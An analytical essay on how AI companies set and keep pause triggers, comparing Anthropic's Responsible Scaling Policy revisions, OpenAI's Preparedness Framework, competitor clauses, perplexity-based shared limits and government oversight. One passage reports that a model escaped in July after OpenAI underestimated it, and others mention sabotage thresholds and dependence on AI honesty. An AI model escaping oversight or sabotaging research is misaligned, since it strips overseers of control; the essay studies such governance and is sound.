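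Nobody could catch an understated forecast by waiting for breaches, because telling a true risk of 4% from a stated 2.4% would take about 170 years of forecasts made every 90 days. The company therefore has to protect the forecast in advance.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The forecasters should be people whose pay doesn't depend on the agent's sales. The product team will know the agent better than they do, so it should still give them its evidence. The way forecasts are combined can decide whether the agent is paused. If two independent forecasters say 3% and 4% and the head of product says 0.1%, the agent keeps running if the average (2.4%) is used but is paused if the median (3%) is used. Using the median stops one person with a stake in the outcome from pulling the result down, but it can also hide one person's justified alarm, so a single high forecast should be enough to start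 a review.

Insiders can also be sincerely wrong. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

Fixing the levels before testing prevents a company from seeing a bad score and then deciding it is acceptable. But a fixed test can go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), predefined tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. These objections to fixed tests are fair, but they don't apply to the limit on risk. A company could keep the limit fixed and let staff replace a test at any time before they see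 a model's results. Later changes would apply only to the next model.

Under the coding agent's rule, the agent keeps its access unless the head of security acts. The company could instead default to a pause, so that the agent loses its access unless someone signs a written approval within 24 hours. At a 4% risk spread over 90 days, each day of delay in pausing costs about $0.7 million in expected losses, so waiting while a committee collects ten more days of data would cost about $7 million. The default would sometimes stop the agent only because the person who should sign is ill, which is a reason to name a deputy.

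Managers also need a way to override the rule, because it will sometimes be wrong. If they have to publish their reasons, outsiders can count the overrides. A company that overrides four pauses out of five isn't really using a 2.5% trigger. Publication can help attackers and plaintiffs, though, so the company might delay publishing the technical details until it has fixed the weakness they reveal.

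Outside judges are the strongest of these safeguards and the hardest to arrange, because they need access to secret information and enough independence to use it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, announced that six METR staff would get access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

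Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Both see how the company works day to day, which is much better than reading a finished report. But bank regulators can punish a bank, whereas METR can only publish and both AI companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, so an embedded evaluator can expose a bad forecast but can't enforce a pause.

### The pause that Anthropic promised

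Anthropic's history shows how hard it is to keep a promise to stop. In version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The policy applied a rule-out standard to its thresholds.

Under the policy, if the ASL-3 protections weren't ready, Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic promised exercises to prepare staff for such incidents.

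Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always included an exception based on competitors' actions. In the 2023 version, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Later versions were much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

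On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system. It kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped the implied promise to pause, and it turned its most demanding standards, such as security against state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry. In their place it offered the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on. It says the goals are not hard commitments.

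One reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its uncertainty about the risk weakened its case, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. Finally, it doubted that one company could meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND considered its own top level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

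*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on GovAI's website that represents only the views of Williams and Freund, gives a further reason. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to take very burdensome measures or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Any trigger has this problem, because the more burdensome the action, the stronger the incentive to skew the forecast that triggers it. A milder action weakens that incentive but also provides less protection.

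Later events fit this account. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its AI research threshold. The closest equivalent in the old policy would have required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to protect against theft by states. The new policy made the statement much less burdensome, and investors may even have liked it. One announcement isn't enough to establish which motive mattered, but it would have been harder to make if meeting the threshold had required a pause.

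### Was the rewrite an improvement?

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and became more positive after studying it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for competitors, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions. They prefer the last option, and had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. They also value the Risk Reports for covering models that only staff can use.

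But their worries are serious. Breaking a clear promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A report in which the company admits to high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. Other companies may weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest commitments it could easily have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level.

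In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the old levels were useful to outsiders because they constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it broke its word. He says many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. The new policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always persuade itself. Mowshowitz also worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause, since the new policy no longer mentions preparing for a pause.

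Both sides are partly right. A promise the company would not have kept protects nobody, and false confidence in it may do harm. But the best time to find out that a promise is too burdensome to keep is before making it, and Anthropic dropped this one just as it was getting close to mattering. Earlier that month, it had admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower AI research threshold. Anthropic presented the timing as a virtue, saying it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", but a precommitment is supposed to hold as those levels approach.

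OpenAI's timing was similar. It announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, 11 days after saying it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. The company said the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited its current systems. That may well be true, but a threshold can't restrain a company much if the company rewrites it whenever a model reaches it.

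A waiting period for changes to the rule would help. For example, the coding agent's company could let anyone tighten the trigger immediately but make any loosening wait six months and apply only to versions of the agent that don't exist yet. The drawback is that a trigger mistakenly set too tight would stay in place for at least six months. Anthropic's rules on changes are weaker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish a revision before it took effect, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also allows publication on the same day.

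### Clarified or loosened?

Anthropic records its changes publicly, so outsiders can check how each one moved the thresholds.

| Revision | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds an AI research threshold but drops tests fixed in advance | Covers more, binds less |
| March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and adds a weapons threshold for help to state programmes | Clearer |
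| May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Removes the lower AI research threshold and limits the higher weapons threshold to harms far beyond COVID-19 | Looser |
| April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold and says that Anthropic may pause in other situations too | Mostly clearer, by Anthropic's account |
| May 2026 | Redefines the higher weapons threshold | Stricter on harm, clearer on ability |
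| July 2026 | Excludes AI progress that is merely steady from the AI research threshold | Looser |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3 protections. Previously, the only insiders the security standard didn't cover were the most sophisticated ones working for a state. After the change, it didn't cover any insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many users getting past the safeguards, not from a few employees who might steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but a company shouldn't relax a standard a week before it has to meet it.

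The March 2025 version had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic then had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The higher threshold was two average years of progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold was 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold.

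The February 2026 rewrite removed the early warning by keeping only the higher step. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. By July, Anthropic had also replaced the fixed baseline with the current baselines, which include the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. If that rate turned out to be 50-fold a year, the threshold would rise from about 1,200-fold to 2,500-fold.

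The July exclusion of steady progress is easier to defend as a matter of definition, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration. But it leaves out the worrying case where AI does nearly all the research while overall progress stays constant. Anthropic would then depend on AI's honesty just as much as if progress had doubled. The separate sabotage threshold covers some of that danger, though under it Anthropic firmly commits only to a report.

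Anthropic loosened the higher weapons threshold, then tightened it. In March 2025 it covered a model that could raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. The February 2026 version applied only to weapons that could do damage far beyond that of COVID-19, which Mowshowitz considered a very high bar. The May revision lowered the required damage to a level comparable to the pandemic's. It also described the required ability more precisely, as being able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists.

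The lower weapons threshold became vaguer. Version 2.2 considered attackers with funding, up to a year and no specialist knowledge, and compared what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The current definition has no such comparison, although a forecaster would need one to estimate the probability that a model would "significantly help" attackers.

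### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic now makes its main promises to delay in an appendix about competitors. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay as needed until it had that argument or lost its lead. Another applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument. Anthropic would then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it could. It also promises "a significant effort", though not necessarily a delay, to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

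These clauses reverse the rule-out standard, under which doubt leads to action. The appendix lets Anthropic continue when it is unsure about its competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies. One clause is especially unlikely to take effect because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If there are three competitors, each with an independent 60% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all three do is 22%. As Mowshowitz points out, neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, a close rival with weaker safety measures.

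OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

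The last condition may provide little protection. If OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and its rival blocks 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective, while letting through almost eight times as many as before. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but it doesn't define "meaningfully" with a number. OpenAI's rule is still better in one respect, because the company has to justify each reduction in public. Anthropic's rule starts at the lower level, so the company has no reduction to announce. A numerical version could combine the two approaches by letting safeguards fall only if independent forecasters estimate that total risk would rise by less than, say, 0.01 percentage points a year.

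### Proposals for a shared stopping point

If competition is what makes pausing hard, developers could adopt the same trigger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a common measure on 22 November. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first and largest stage of training. Its logarithm is the logarithmic penalty used earlier to score forecasts, averaged over all the tokens (pieces of words or code) in a text:

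> log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower figure means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's figure on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

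He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Log-perplexity works well as a trigger because it usually falls smoothly as training grows, so developers can forecast it before a run starts. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and the forecast for a new model has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the forecast is 0.72, the chance of ending below the limit is about 2%. If it is 0.71, the chance is 16%. A shared rule could prohibit any run with more than a 10% chance of crossing the limit.

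Developers would first have to make their figures comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total penalty of 1,000. The model that splits the file into 1,250 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,500 scores 0.67 and appears to be past the limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would solve this, but the companies would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of training.

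Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected on 4 December that a limit on the first stage of training might push companies to do more reinforcement learning afterwards, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a log-perplexity near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on perplexity alone would treat them the same. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggested that a perplexity limit could still be better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

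On 30 November, four days before Kaplan's reply, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for successive limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or what would count as passing. It also names no outside body to check the results, so each company could measure itself on its own private code and judge its own safeguards. Pachocki's essay at least suggests a range of values, but it doesn't fix a limit or define the milestone.

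Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to limit the speed of AI progress, as he argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that trains a new model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the proposed waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

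Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". This is simpler to check than a forecast, but the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) doesn't specify how large an advance counts, or what Anthropic would have to find during the 14 days to extend the wait. Häggström considers the period absurdly short. If self-improving AI needed about six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. Even 84 days overstates the delay, since the previous model can continue the research during each wait.

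Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress on safety and security by January. This restart condition lets the company both set the standard and judge whether it has been met.

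### Should governments set the limit?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei was proposing the rules while his own company was winning the race. The coding agent example shows that self-policing is a problem even if everyone is sincere. A company that bears a quarter of the losses will rationally set its pause threshold four times too high. Better forecasts won't correct that, so somebody who answers to the people at risk has to set the threshold.

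Anthropic's current policy states that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated research risks. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they have followed the law. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) supports both points but doubts that liability is enough by itself, since a company can't pay for a catastrophe that destroys it.

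The best argument against government control is that officials have interests too. In his review of Anthropic's rewrite, Mowshowitz warned that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it to pressure a company for unrelated reasons. Legislatures are also slow, and a limit written into law could go out of date within months.

Dividing the work would reduce both problems. A legislature could set the maximum acceptable probability of each kind of catastrophe, since that limit depends on values and shouldn't need frequent revision. An independent regulator could choose the tests and forecasters, and a court could hear appeals against a pause. The developer would supply evidence but not set the limit. The coding agent's likely breaches fall well below the scale that frontier AI laws cover, but its customers could get some of the same protection by contract. They could write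 the 2.5% pause level into their agreements, name an outside forecaster, and require the company to get their consent before raising the level.
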